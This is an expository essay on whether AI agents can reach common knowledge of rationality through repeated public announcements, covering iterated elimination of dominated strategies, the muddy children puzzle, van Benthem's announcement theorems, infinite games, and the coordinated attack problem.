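# Can common knowledge of rationality arise from repeated public announcements among AI agents?

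## Games, knowledge and public announcements

Common knowledge of rationality is the assumption that every player in a game chooses rationally, knows that the others do, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Under this assumption, a player can often work out what an opponent will do without having met them. Game theorists have mostly studied what follows from the assumption rather than how players could come to satisfy it. The latter question is pressing when the players are AI agents, which bargain or share out work with other programs whose reasoning they cannot inspect.

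### Games and dominated strategies

A game in matrix form consists of a set of players, each player's strategies (available actions), and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. The players choose without seeing one another's choices. In the game below, Ann picks a row and Bob picks a column. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| | Left | Right |
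|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

A strategy is strictly dominated if a single alternative does better whatever the other players do. Bob's Right is strictly dominated because it earns him 0 in either row, while Left earns him 1. Neither of Ann's strategies is strictly dominated initially, because Up does better than Down if Bob plays Left and worse if he plays Right.

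Iterated elimination means deleting all strictly dominated strategies, then repeating this on the smaller game until none are left. Here the first round deletes Right. Bob then has only Left, against which Ann earns 2 from Up and 1 from Down, so the second round deletes Down and leaves only (Up, Left).

The two rounds require different things of the players. Bob only has to be rational to avoid Right. To choose Up, Ann has to be rational and confident that Bob is too, because Down gives her 1 for certain, while Up gives her 2 if Bob acts rationally and nothing if he doesn't. If a game took a third round, Bob would have to know that Ann knows he is rational, and every further round would add another layer of knowledge.

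Elimination often stops before it reaches a single cell. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), elimination removes one of each player's three strategies. The four remaining cells survive all later rounds because each of Ann's two remaining strategies is her better reply to one of Bob's, and the same is true of his replies to hers. Deleted strategies never need to be restored, because a strategy that is dominated against a set of possible opposing moves stays dominated when that set shrinks.

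### Knowledge, belief and common knowledge

Logicians use an epistemic model to state exactly what an agent knows. The model consists of a set of possible situations, called worlds, and specifies which worlds each agent cannot tell apart. An agent knows a statement at a world if the statement is true there and at every other world the agent cannot tell from it.

The matrix above can serve as a small model, with its four cells as the worlds. Suppose Ann and Bob have each decided but have not seen the other's choice. Ann knows her row but not Bob's column, so if she plays Up, she cannot tell (Up, Left) from (Up, Right). She also knows that Bob knows which column he has picked.

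Under this definition, an agent can only know things that are true, because it never rules out the actual world. Unlike any human, an agent also knows every logical consequence of what it knows, however long it would take to derive.

Belief can be false. Ann may be entirely convinced that Bob is rational, and Bob may still play Right. Game theorists usually count a player as believing something when the player gives it probability 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes hard information, which is true and which no later evidence could overturn, from soft information, which an agent may have to revise. A player's information about its own choice is hard, while its view of how well another agent reasons would normally be soft.

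A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think she is the only one who knows. When one student mentions it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on, so the fact becomes common knowledge. If E(F) means "everyone knows F", then F is common knowledge when E(F), E(E(F)), E(E(E(F))) and so on without end are all true.

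The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in his book *Convention* (1969). Because finite minds cannot hold infinitely many separate thoughts, he looked for a finite basis from which the whole list would follow. The student's remark is such a basis. Everyone has reason to believe that the student made it, the remark gives everyone reason to believe that the others have that reason too, and it indicates that the instructor will be late. If the students also know that they share the same standards of reasoning, they have reason to believe every level of the list, whether or not anyone thinks it through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge" because his account does not guarantee that the shared belief is true.

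The condition about shared standards is harmless when the fact is that an instructor is late, but it already assumes much of what one hoped to establish when the fact is that the agents themselves are rational.

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann independently defined common knowledge, and his version is the easiest to check in a model. He counts a fact as common knowledge if it is true at every reachable world. A world is reachable if a chain of steps leads to it from the actual world, with each step linking two worlds that some agent cannot tell apart.

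His paper uses a model with four worlds, a, b, c and d, to show how far common knowledge is from mutual knowledge. The actual world is a. Agent 1 cannot tell a from b, or c from d. Agent 2 cannot tell a, b and c apart but would recognise d. Both agents therefore know that d is not the actual world. But agent 2 cannot rule out c, and at c agent 1 could not rule out d. Agent 2 therefore does not know whether agent 1 has ruled out d, so it is not common knowledge that d is not the actual world.

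Aumann also mentioned how two people might close such a gap. If they tell each other their probabilities for some event, and trust each other, those probabilities become common knowledge. The trust condition matters a great deal when the speakers are strangers.

### Public announcements and the muddy children

In 1989 the logician Jan Plaza defined public announcement as an operation on models. When a statement is announced, all agents together and openly discard every world where it is false. Their ability to tell the remaining worlds apart doesn't change. The operation applies only to true statements that everyone hears and accepts, so it doesn't cover messages that might get lost. If the statement is a plain fact about the world, it becomes common knowledge at once, because no world is left where it is false. A statement about what agents know may not become common knowledge, because discarding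 worlds can change whether it is true.

The standard illustration is the muddy children puzzle, which *Rational Dynamics and Epistemic Logic in Games* (van Benthem, 2006) uses as a running example. Three children have been playing outside, and the first two have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees the others' faces but not its own. Their father says that at least one of them is dirty, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if he or she is dirty. The children answer truthfully and at the same time.

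D stands for dirty and C for clean, in the order of the children, so the actual world is DDC. There are eight possible worlds before the father speaks. Every child can see mud on somebody, so it is already mutual knowledge that somebody is dirty. It is not common knowledge, because child 1 cannot rule out CDC, and at CDC child 2 would see two clean faces and could not rule out CCC. Child 1 must therefore allow that child 2 might consider it possible that everyone is clean. The father's remark publicly rules out CCC, which makes it common knowledge that somebody is dirty.

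The first round of answers eliminates three more worlds, those with only one dirty child. In each of them, that child would see only clean faces and would now know its own state, but no child claims to know. Child 1 had considered both DDC and CDC possible. With CDC eliminated, it knows that it is dirty, and child 2 reaches the same conclusion in the same way. Child 3 still cannot decide between DDC and DDD. In the next round, then, the two dirty children answer that they know and the clean one answers that it doesn't, which fits only DDC.

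| What everyone hears | Worlds discarded | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 8 |
| At least one child is dirty | CCC | 7 |
| Nobody knows his or her own state | DCC, CDC, CCD | 4 |
| Children 1 and 2 know, child 3 does not | DDD, DCD, CDD | 1 |

If all three children are dirty, the numbers are the same, but the last two announcements are now identical. The first "nobody knows" removes the worlds with one dirty child, and the second removes the worlds with two, leaving only DDD. The same sentence can remove new worlds because its truth depends on what the children know, which the previous round changed. At DDC, "nobody knows" is true before the first round of answers and false afterwards. The second "nobody knows" stops being true once the children hear it, because they then all know that they are dirty. With k dirty children, nobody knows for the first k − 1 rounds, and in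 the next round all k speak up together.

This process could not start without the father's remark. In the full model of eight worlds, no child knows its own state at any world, so the announcement "nobody knows" is true everywhere and eliminates no worlds, however often the children repeat it.

The puzzle also depends on the children reasoning correctly and trusting one another to do so. Suppose that only child 2 is dirty, but that child 2 is too slow to work this out from seeing two clean faces. Nobody claims to know. Child 1, who sees one dirty face, reasons exactly as before and wrongly concludes that it is dirty too. The announcements produce common knowledge about the mud because it was common knowledge from the start that the children reason competently.

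### What follows from common knowledge of rationality

Game theorists had connected rationality with the elimination of strategies before anyone brought in announcements. In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently proposed the concept of rationalizability. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the other players will do, and that belief gives weight only to strategies that are themselves best responses to beliefs of the same kind. Pearce proved that a strategy is a best response to some belief exactly when no alternative strictly dominates it. It follows that the rationalizable strategies are the ones that survive iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies, as Halpern and Pass (2018) explain in *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*.

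This match is exact only if the dominating alternative can be a lottery over strategies. Suppose Bob can play Left or Right, and Ann has three strategies. The first yields her 3 against Left and 0 against Right, the second yields 0 against Left and 3 against Right, and the third yields 1 against either. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives Ann 1.5 on average whatever Bob does, so no belief about Bob makes the third strategy her best choice. With three or more players, the match also requires allowing a player to believe that the others' choices are correlated.

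In 1988 Tommy Tan and Sérgio Werlang linked these strategies to the players' beliefs about one another. They showed that in any model of a game, if the players at a world are all rational (each maximises expected payoff given its beliefs) and commonly believe that they are, the strategies they play there survive iterated elimination. Conversely, every game has a model in which the strategies playable under those conditions are exactly the surviving ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the result for common belief, with probability 1 at every level. Halpern and Pass use the term common knowledge, but their formal condition also rests on probability 1, so the theorem does not require knowledge in the strict sense.

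In Ann and Bob's game, a rational Bob plays Left. Ann believes that he is rational, so she gives Left probability 1 and plays Up. The converse follows from a model with a single world, in which they play (Up, Left). Both are choosing their best reply, so both are rational. Everything true in a one-world model is common knowledge, so their rationality is too.

In that small model, Ann and Bob have common knowledge of their rationality without any interaction, because the modeler left out every world where one of them is irrational. Tan and Werlang proved what players will do once they have common knowledge of rationality, but left open how players would get it.

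Van Benthem replaced the assumption of common knowledge of rationality with a process, showing that repeatedly announcing that the players are rational removes the same strategies as iterated elimination. It is disputed whether AI agents that cannot verify one another's reasoning could acquire common knowledge of rationality in this way. One view is that they can, by learning of each other's rationality from messages that all of them receive openly and have grounds to trust. On another reading, each announcement is a step that every agent works through in its own reasoning, and no messages are sent. Sceptics reply that an unverified claim of rationality proves nothing, since an irrational or deceitful agent could make the same claim. Others doubt that the agents need common knowledge of rationality, since weaker beliefs about one another may be enough for them to choose well.

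## How repeated announcements of rationality remove dominated strategies

### From a matrix to an epistemic model

Van Benthem demonstrates the process on a game with three actions per player. Ann picks the row and Bob the column, and each cell again gives Ann's payoff first.

| | Bob plays a | Bob plays b | Bob plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays d** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann plays e** | 0, 2 | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |
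| **Ann plays f** | 0, 1 | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

He reads the matrix as an epistemic model, like the smaller one earlier. The nine cells are the worlds, and each player knows their own action but not the other's. The model fixes the payoffs in each cell, so the players have common knowledge of what each would earn from every combination of actions.

The model describes the moment after both players have decided and before either has acted. Van Benthem concedes that this may seem naive, because people deliberate to find out what to do, while these players know from the start. He accepts this to keep the models simple.

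The players now tell each other things about their choices, although van Benthem prefers to think of this as a conversation that each player imagines. He wants a statement that players could make in any game without naming an action. Naming their actions would end all uncertainty, but he finds that as uninteresting as solving a card game by showing one's hand. As with the muddy children, each player must also know the statement is true before making it.

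"My action is the best reply to yours" fails this last condition. An action is a best reply at a world if the player could not have earned more there by switching, given the other player's action. Bob's a is his best reply to d and to e, but against f he would earn 4 from b and only 1 from a. His b is a best reply only to f, and c is never one. Since Bob doesn't know Ann's row, he cannot know that his action is a best reply at any of the nine worlds, although it is one at three of them.

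### Announcing weak rationality

Players can know something more modest, namely that no alternative was certain to be better. Van Benthem calls this weak rationality. For a player j, he defines it as

WR(j) = ⋀ₐ ⟨j⟩ (j's action is at least as good for j as a)

Here ⋀ₐ means "for every alternative action a that is still in the model", and ⟨j⟩ means "j considers it possible that". What follows ⟨j⟩ must be true in at least one world that j cannot distinguish from the actual one.

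A weakly rational agent always knows that it is weakly rational. Whether WR(j) is true depends only on j's own action and on which worlds j considers possible, and both are the same at all worlds that j cannot tell apart. If WR(j) is true at one of these worlds, it is true at all of them, which is what it means for j to know it. Ann can therefore truthfully announce that she is weakly rational without any information about Bob's choice.

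WR(j) is false when some alternative does better than j's action at every world j considers possible. That alternative strictly dominates j's action, because it does better whatever the other player may still do. Announcing that both players are weakly rational therefore removes exactly the strictly dominated rows and columns.

In the matrix above, column a dominates column c because a earns Bob 3, 2 and 1 in the three rows, while c earns him 1, 0 and 0. Each of Ann's rows is the best reply to one column, so none of them is dominated yet. The first announcement therefore removes only column c. Each repetition removes one more row or column.

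| Announcement | What it removes | Why | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | nothing | | 9 |
| First | column c | a earns Bob 3, 2, 1 and c earns him 1, 0, 0 | 6 |
| Second | row f | d earns Ann 2, 2 and f earns her 0, 1 | 4 |
| Third | column b | a earns Bob 3, 2 and b earns him 2, 0 | 2 |
| Fourth | row e | d earns Ann 2 and e earns her 0 | 1 |

Only (d, a) is left, so a fifth announcement would change nothing. A three-by-three game allows at most four effective announcements, because each one removes at least one row or column, and at least one of each always remains.

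### Why the announcements match elimination

Van Benthem proved that in every finite game, the worlds that remain after repeated announcements of weak rationality are exactly the cells that survive iterated elimination of dominated strategies. His proof compares one announcement with one round of elimination.

Suppose the current model is a complete grid, with one world for every combination of the remaining actions. WR(j) fails at exactly the worlds in j's dominated rows or columns, so an announcement of rationality deletes the same rows and columns as a round of elimination. The remaining worlds again form a complete grid, so the same reasoning applies to the next announcement. Since both processes start with the same matrix, they make the same deletions in every round and stop in the same round.

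Each announcement also leaves at least one world. Ann's best action against any one of Bob's remaining columns cannot be strictly dominated, because no other action earns her more against that column. The same is true of Bob's best action against any one of Ann's remaining rows.

Van Benthem calls the theorem mathematically elementary and says it largely restates what was already known. His contribution is to describe each deletion as a change in what the players know.

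That account depends on every announcement being true. Suppose Ann had chosen e and Bob had chosen a. Ann could truthfully announce her weak rationality three times, because she would still consider it possible that Bob had picked b, against which e earns her 4. After the third announcement removes column b, she knows that e earns her 0 and that d would have earned her 2, so she can no longer truthfully make the announcement. Her earlier announcements were true, but she chose e without reasoning far enough to rule out b. The worlds that survive are those at which both players could truthfully repeat the announcement forever.

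### Why one announcement is not enough

One might expect a single announcement of "everyone is weakly rational" to make that fact common knowledge. In this game it doesn't.

Ann's weak rationality is common knowledge before the first announcement, because none of her rows is dominated and she is therefore weakly rational at all nine worlds. Bob's is not, since Ann cannot rule out that he has picked c. The first announcement removes column c. Bob is weakly rational at all six remaining worlds, so his weak rationality becomes common knowledge. But f was worth playing only against c, so Ann is no longer weakly rational at the two remaining worlds in row f, and her weak rationality is no longer common knowledge.

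The second announcement removes row f, which restores common knowledge that Ann is weakly rational. It also removes the only row that made b worth playing, so Bob's weak rationality is no longer common knowledge. The third announcement restores common knowledge of Bob's weak rationality but removes it for Ann. It is common knowledge that both are weakly rational only after the fourth announcement.

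An agent's weak rationality depends on which worlds it considers possible, and each announcement changes those worlds. The players therefore have to repeat the announcement until it removes no more worlds.

### Strong rationality

A player could also make a bolder claim, that their action might be the best of all. Van Benthem calls this strong rationality:

SR(j) = ⟨j⟩ ⋀ₐ (j's action is at least as good for j as a)

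The definition of strong rationality reverses the order of the two symbols. Ann is strongly rational if she considers possible a single column against which her action is at least as good as every alternative, whereas weak rationality allows a different column for each alternative. Van Benthem also extends ⋀ₐ to cover every action in the original game, including deleted ones. SR(j) is then true exactly when j considers it possible that its action is a best reply. As with weak rationality, an agent that is strongly rational knows that it is.

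Strong rationality implies weak rationality, but the converse fails in van Benthem's second game.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **d** | 2, 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **e** | 0, 0 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **f** | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Both players are weakly rational at all nine worlds, so announcing weak rationality removes none of them. Ann can defend d against e by supposing that Bob plays a, and against f by supposing that he plays b, where d and f both earn her 1. Bob can defend c against a by supposing that Ann plays e, and against b by supposing that she plays d. Strategy f weakly dominates d, since d never does better than f and sometimes does worse, but the elimination discussed here deletes only strictly dominated strategies.

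Ann's best reply is f against a and c, and e against b, so d is never best. Bob's best reply is a against d, and b against e and f, so c is never best. The first announcement of strong rationality therefore removes row d and column c, leaving four worlds. With d gone, a is no longer a best reply for Bob, so the second announcement removes column a. With a and c gone, f is no longer a best reply for Ann, so the third removes row f. Only (e, b) remains, where Ann earns 4 and Bob earns 2.

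In this game, the two notions no longer differ once a lottery over actions can dominate an action. If Ann plays e with probability 0.2 and f with probability 0.8, she expects 2.4, 1.6 and 1.8 against the three columns, while d earns her 2, 1 and 1. If Bob plays a with probability 0.4 and b with probability 0.6, he expects 1.2, 1.2 and 1.6 against the three rows, while c always earns him 1. Elimination with lotteries therefore deletes d and c in its first round, then a, then f, and also ends at (e, b). Van Benthem's models leave out lotteries and probabilities. He suggests that adding lotteries may let the two symbols in the formulas swap places without changing the result.

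He identifies repeated announcement of strong rationality with the rationalizability procedure of Bernheim and Pearce, which is correct only if each belief is a certainty about what the other player will do. Suppose Bob has two columns, and Ann has one action that earns her 3 against the first and 0 against the second, another that earns her 0 and 3, and a safe action that earns her 2 against either. The safe action is not the best reply to either column, so announcing strong rationality removes it. But if Ann thinks the columns are equally likely, she expects 2 from the safe action and only 1.5 from each of the others. No lottery over the other two actions strictly dominates the safe action either.

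An agent that hedges in this way maximises its expected payoff, but it could not truthfully announce that it is strongly rational. Agents that are unsure about one another have good reason to hedge, so weak rationality is safer for them to announce, even though announcing it removes fewer strategies.

### Where the announcements stop

When repeating an announcement removes no more worlds, the model that remains is called the announcement limit. If this model contains any worlds, the announced statement is true at all of them and is therefore common knowledge there. Van Benthem then calls the statement self-fulfilling in the initial model. If no worlds remain, he calls it self-refuting.

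In the muddy children puzzle, the announcement "nobody knows his or her own state" is self-refuting. Repeating it after the father's remark eventually leaves only the world where all three children are dirty. Everyone then knows their own state, so a further announcement would remove that world too. Repeated announcements of rationality instead end in common knowledge of rationality.

Weak rationality is self-fulfilling in every finite game, since each round leaves some world. For strong rationality, van Benthem gives a different argument. It starts at any cell of the full matrix and moves within that column to Ann's best reply, then within that row to Bob's best reply, and so on. Because the matrix is finite, the path eventually revisits a cell and forms a loop. At every cell on the loop, each player considers possible some cell of the loop where their own action is a best reply, so no announcement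 of strong rationality can remove any cell on the loop.

The shortest loop is a single cell in which both actions are best replies to each other, called a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium survives the announcements, and longer loops can survive too. In one of van Benthem's examples, the announcements remove a column and then a row from a three-by-three game, leaving four cells. In each of these cells, only one player has chosen a best reply.

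The argument works only if the model contains the full matrix of strategy profiles. If a model of the second game contained only the world (d, c), neither player would be strongly rational there, so the first announcement would remove that world and leave the model empty.

How much the players learn varies with the game. In van Benthem's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns nothing. Defection strictly dominates cooperation for both players, so a single joint announcement of rationality reduces four worlds to one. The players end with common knowledge of their rationality and a payoff of 1 each, although each would have earned 2 if both had cooperated.

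In Battle of the Sexes, the announcement removes nothing. Ann and Bob want to meet, but they prefer different places.

| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| **First place** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Second place** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Each place is the best choice if the other player goes there. Both players are therefore strongly rational at all four worlds, including the two where they miss each other and earn nothing. Their rationality is common knowledge before anyone speaks, but this knowledge doesn't help them meet.

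Van Benthem points out that outside information can start such a process, as the father's remark does in the puzzle. If Ann and Bob learned publicly that Bob will not go to the second place, two worlds would remain. The next announcement of rationality would remove the world where Ann goes to the second place alone. So agents that need to coordinate may need an announcement about something other than rationality.

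### Fixed points and the order of speaking

The limit of strong rationality can also be described without any announcements. Call a set of worlds self-supporting if, at each world in the set, every player considers possible some world in the same set where their own action is a best reply. Van Benthem proves that the announcement limit is the largest self-supporting set. Writing B(j) for "j's action is a best reply", he defines this set with the formula

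νP. ⟨Ann⟩ (B(Ann) ∧ P) ∧ ⟨Bob⟩ (B(Bob) ∧ P)

The part after the full stop is a test that takes a set P and returns the worlds that P supports. A fixed point is a set that the test returns unchanged, and ν denotes the greatest fixed point.

Announcements never remove a world that belongs to a self-supporting set, because the worlds that support it also remain. The limit is also self-supporting, since otherwise another announcement would remove a world from it. The limit is therefore the largest self-supporting set.

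In Battle of the Sexes, the set of all four worlds is self-supporting, and so is each of the two worlds where the players meet, taken alone. Repeated announcements of rationality leave the largest self-supporting set and give the players no reason to settle on a smaller one.

The same description explains why the order of speaking does not affect the limit. In the second game, suppose Ann and Bob take turns announcing their own strong rationality. If Ann begins, she removes d, then Bob removes a and c together, and then Ann removes f. If Bob begins, he removes c, then Ann removes d, then Bob removes a, and then Ann removes f. The second route takes one more announcement, but both end at (e, b).

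Strong rationality requires only that certain worlds remain possible, so a world that fails this requirement cannot come to meet it when other worlds are removed. Changing the order in which players make their announcements can therefore only delay that world's removal. For the same reason, the limit of strong rationality always lies inside the limit of weak rationality.

In the muddy children puzzle, the order of announcements does matter. Suppose again that only the first two children are dirty, and that the children answer one at a time after the father's remark. Child 1 doesn't know whether it is dirty, and saying so removes only the world where it alone is dirty. Child 2 now knows that it is dirty and says so, which leaves two worlds that differ only in whether child 1 is dirty, so child 1 never finds out. Child 2's "I know" was false before child 1 spoke and true afterwards, so removing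 a world made a false statement true, which cannot happen with strong rationality.

This property also makes strong rationality easier to reason about formally. Van Benthem defines the limits of repeatedly announcing arbitrary statements in a fixed-point logic for which no algorithm can decide the validity of every formula. As he reports, Dawar, Grädel and Kreutzer showed in 2004 that a simpler fixed-point logic cannot always express these limits. The simpler logic is enough for statements only about what agents consider possible, such as strong rationality, and an algorithm can decide the validity of all its formulas. Van Benthem also extends the method to games in which players move in turn, where a similar announcement reproduces backward induction. In *Game Solution, Epistemic Dynamics and Fixed-Point Logics*, van Benthem and Gheerbrant (2010) prove this account equivalent to other logical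 definitions of backward induction.

### Which alternatives count

*Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* (Apt and Zvesper, 2010) extends the theorem to games with any number of players and any number of strategies, including infinitely many. It also allows many standards of optimality, which can differ between players. Each player repeatedly announces that they will not play any strategy that fails their own standard in the game as it currently stands. The strategies that remain in the limit are those that survive when the players repeatedly delete the ones that fail.

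A difficulty arises when the announcement is about rationality, which here means choosing optimally given what one knows. Suppose Bob has picked c in the first game. He knows this, so he considers only the worlds in column c possible. In the smaller game made up of those worlds, c is his only strategy. If he judges c only against the strategies in that smaller game, nothing beats it, and he counts as rational. The same reasoning makes every player rational at every world, so the announcement removes nothing, however often it is repeated.

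Apt and Zvesper therefore distinguish local standards, which compare a strategy only with others in the restricted game, from global standards, which compare it with every strategy in the original game. Under a global standard, Bob has to compare c with a, and he fails the standard. Their theorem for announcements of rationality requires that a strategy's optimality depend only on what the other players may do, not on which of the player's own strategies remain in the game. Global standards meet this condition.

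Another way to avoid the difficulty is van Benthem's weak rationality, which compares a player's action with every action left in the current model, including those the player knows they have not chosen. In a finite game, this gives the same result as comparing it with all the original strategies. If a deleted strategy dominates a remaining one, then some other strategy dominated the deleted one when it was removed, and so also dominates the remaining one. If that strategy was also deleted, the same argument applies to it, and because the game is finite, repeating the argument eventually reaches a dominating strategy that has not been deleted.

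The standard of rationality matters even without announcements. Apt and Zvesper (2018), in *Common Beliefs and Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*, consider a model in which each player knows what everyone has chosen. Under a local standard, all players are rational at every world of this model, and this is common knowledge, but it rules out no strategies. If players instead avoid strategies that any strategy in the original game strictly dominates, common knowledge of rationality limits them to the surviving strategies in every model. The theorem about common knowledge doesn't extend to weak dominance, but the result about announcements does.

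If an agent announces "I chose the best option I had", its listeners may learn nothing unless they also know which options it compared.

Both papers also restrict the starting model. Suppose there are only two worlds, (Up, Left) and (Down, Right), perhaps because both players act on the same signal. If Ann's announcement rules out Down and Bob's rules out Left, no world remains, even though the cell (Up, Right) is still in the matrix. Apt and Zvesper avoid this by starting with a world for every combination of strategies, which represents players who have chosen privately and exchanged no information.

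They also assume that the players must follow a fixed protocol. The players don't choose whether to make an announcement or consider what they might gain from a false one. The theorems therefore show what truthful announcements accomplish, but not why the players would be truthful.

### Infinite games

When players have infinitely many strategies, it can matter whether they still compare a strategy with those they have already deleted. *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games* (Crescenzi, 2026) compares two procedures. In nested elimination, a player may delete a strategy only if one that is still in the game dominates it. In universal elimination, the dominating strategy may be one the player has already deleted.

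His simplest example has a single player, who names a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. Every number is dominated because a larger one is always available, so universal elimination leaves nothing. In nested elimination, the player could first delete every number above 1/2 and then every number below it. The number 1/2 would survive only because all the better choices had already been deleted, and a different order of deletion could leave any other number instead. A public announcement cannot have this effect, because it removes all the worlds where the announced statement is false at once. In this game no number is even weakly rational, so the player cannot truthfully announce that he is rational.

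In another of Crescenzi's examples, the two procedures differ even though the order of deletion doesn't matter. Ann chooses from 0, 2/3, 4/5 and so on, or picks 1. Bob chooses from 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and so on, or picks 1. Each receives the smaller of the two numbers, except that both receive nothing if both pick 1. At first only Ann's 0 is dominated. Once it is deleted, Bob's 1/2 is dominated, then Ann's 2/3, then Bob's 3/4, and so on. The process doesn't finish in any finite number of rounds, and after infinitely many, only the cell where both pick 1 remains.

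Nested elimination stops there, because neither player has another strategy left to compare with 1. Universal elimination takes one more step, because it still allows comparison with deleted strategies. Against an opponent who picks 1, Ann would have earned 2/3 by playing the deleted strategy 2/3, so her 1 is dominated too. Bob's 1 is dominated for the same reason, so no strategy survives.

The two ways of comparing actions, which agree in finite games, therefore lead to opposite results here. If players compare their actions only with those in the current model, as in van Benthem's weak rationality, they end with common knowledge that both are weakly rational, at a cell where both earn nothing. Comparing them with every original action instead makes the announcement self-refuting. Universal elimination is the better guide to what rational players can do because, as Crescenzi reports, Yi-Chun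 Chen, Ngo Van Long and Xiao Luo proved in 2007 that a combination of strategies is compatible with common knowledge of rationality exactly when it survives universal elimination.

Crescenzi's main result is that the simpler nested procedure has the same outcome as the other procedure exactly when all of its possible end points meet one condition. Any surviving strategy that is dominated by a strategy in the original game must also be dominated by one that nothing else dominates. The last example fails this condition because, against an opponent who picks 1, every number below 1 is worse than some larger number below 1.

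All finite games meet the condition, as do games with compact strategy sets and upper semicontinuous payoffs. Roughly, this means that the sets include their limit points and that payoffs do not suddenly drop at a limit. If the single player above could also name 1, both procedures would leave only 1. Crescenzi considers only domination by a single strategy, but credits Julien Manili (2026) with conditions under which the procedures also agree when lotteries over strategies can dominate.

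Agents that quote prices with a fixed number of digits, up to some maximum, play finite games, so they do not face these problems. They may still need many rounds. If two agents can each quote 1,000 different prices, at most 1,998 announcements can be effective.

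## The view that agents can learn of each other's rationality from public messages

Apt and Zvesper describe repeated announcements as a way for players to learn how a game will be played. Once further announcements change nothing, they write, "rationality has been learned by all players". Van Benthem prefers to treat the announcements as imaginary, but he allows that they could be real. If they are real, agents that start out unsure of one another's rationality could acquire common knowledge of it by exchanging messages.

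People would find this conversation strange, and some would lie. AI agents suit it better because their designers can program them to follow its rules. Suppose two firms send purchasing agents, again called Ann and Bob, to an online marketplace. The operator publishes the payoffs and keeps a log that every agent must read and none can edit. Each agent privately chooses an action. Then, in every round, the agent posts "yes" if that action is weakly rational given the log so far, and "no" otherwise.

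Suppose the two agents play van Benthem's three-by-three game and have picked d and a. Both then post "yes" in every round. Their posts rule out the same rows and columns as the announcements did. After four rounds, each agent knows the other's action, though neither has named an action. By then it is also common knowledge that both are weakly rational.

The posts are informative because they could have been different. If Ann had picked e, for example, she would have had to post "no" in the fourth round. The designers therefore have to guarantee that agents report truthfully on their own choices, not that every agent is rational. Guaranteeing rationality would make the messages pointless.

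A shared log also avoids the usual gap between what everyone knows and what is common knowledge. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, consider processors that share a single memory. If everything they know comes from that memory, whatever one knows is common knowledge among them all. When each processor has its own memory and they communicate over a network, they can all know a fact without it being common knowledge.

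### What the designers have to guarantee

The log works in this way only if the agents have common knowledge of the payoffs and make only true statements. They must also follow a protocol that none of them can depart from, and use a channel where each agent can see that all the others are using it.

The agents could also learn the payoffs from messages. *Distributed iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies* (Witzel, Apt and Zvesper, 2018) starts with players who know only their own preferences and truthfully tell one another about them. But it assumes common knowledge of the players' rationality, which the marketplace log is supposed to establish. A designer who wanted agents to learn both payoffs and rationality from messages would need them to be truthful about what they want and how they choose.

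Sceptics of this view point out that truthfulness is hard to enforce when a statement concerns an agent's own reasoning. Witzel and colleagues rule out lies and leave aside why the players communicate at all. They observe that for artificial agents this could amount to assuming that the agents cannot communicate strategically. That is an awkward assumption about agents that can reason through many rounds of elimination. They also point out that behaviour is harder to fake than words, so a log of what agents did in earlier games might be more credible than a log of their claims.

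Another difficulty is that agents need some common knowledge about the channel before a public announcement can create more. In the muddy children puzzle, the father says that somebody is dirty. Halpern and Moses note that this becomes common knowledge only if it is already common knowledge that the children know whatever he announces publicly.

Designers can supply this common knowledge. Halpern and Moses borrow from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall the idea that a group can get common knowledge by witnessing something together or by belonging to the same community, as licensed drivers have common knowledge of what a red light means. For computers, Halpern and Moses compare community membership to information that designers put into every processor before it joins the system. The marketplace operator could install the rules of the log this way, provided that every agent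 also knows that the others have received them.

### When messages can go missing

A log that serves agents on different computers depends on messages, which can get lost. Halpern and Moses work out the consequences using the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978.

Two divisions of an army are camped on hills overlooking an enemy. They win if they attack together, and a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no prior plan, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

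General B receives the message "attack at dawn" from General A. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A will not attack. B therefore sends an acknowledgement. If it arrives, A knows that B knows, but B cannot be sure that it arrived. B knows that A would not attack without the acknowledgement, so B waits for A to confirm receiving it, and so on. Each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge.

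No number of messages is enough to coordinate the attack, even if every message arrives. Suppose some number were enough, and take the smallest such number. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general may ever attack alone, the other must attack even if it did not arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary, so a smaller number would have been enough, which is a contradiction. The number cannot be zero either, because B would then not have heard of the attack.

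Halpern and Moses trace the failure to a lack of common knowledge. They prove that communication cannot produce new common knowledge in a system that does not guarantee delivery. They also prove that if a system guarantees coordination, an attack must be common knowledge between the generals when they carry it out (as stated in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*).

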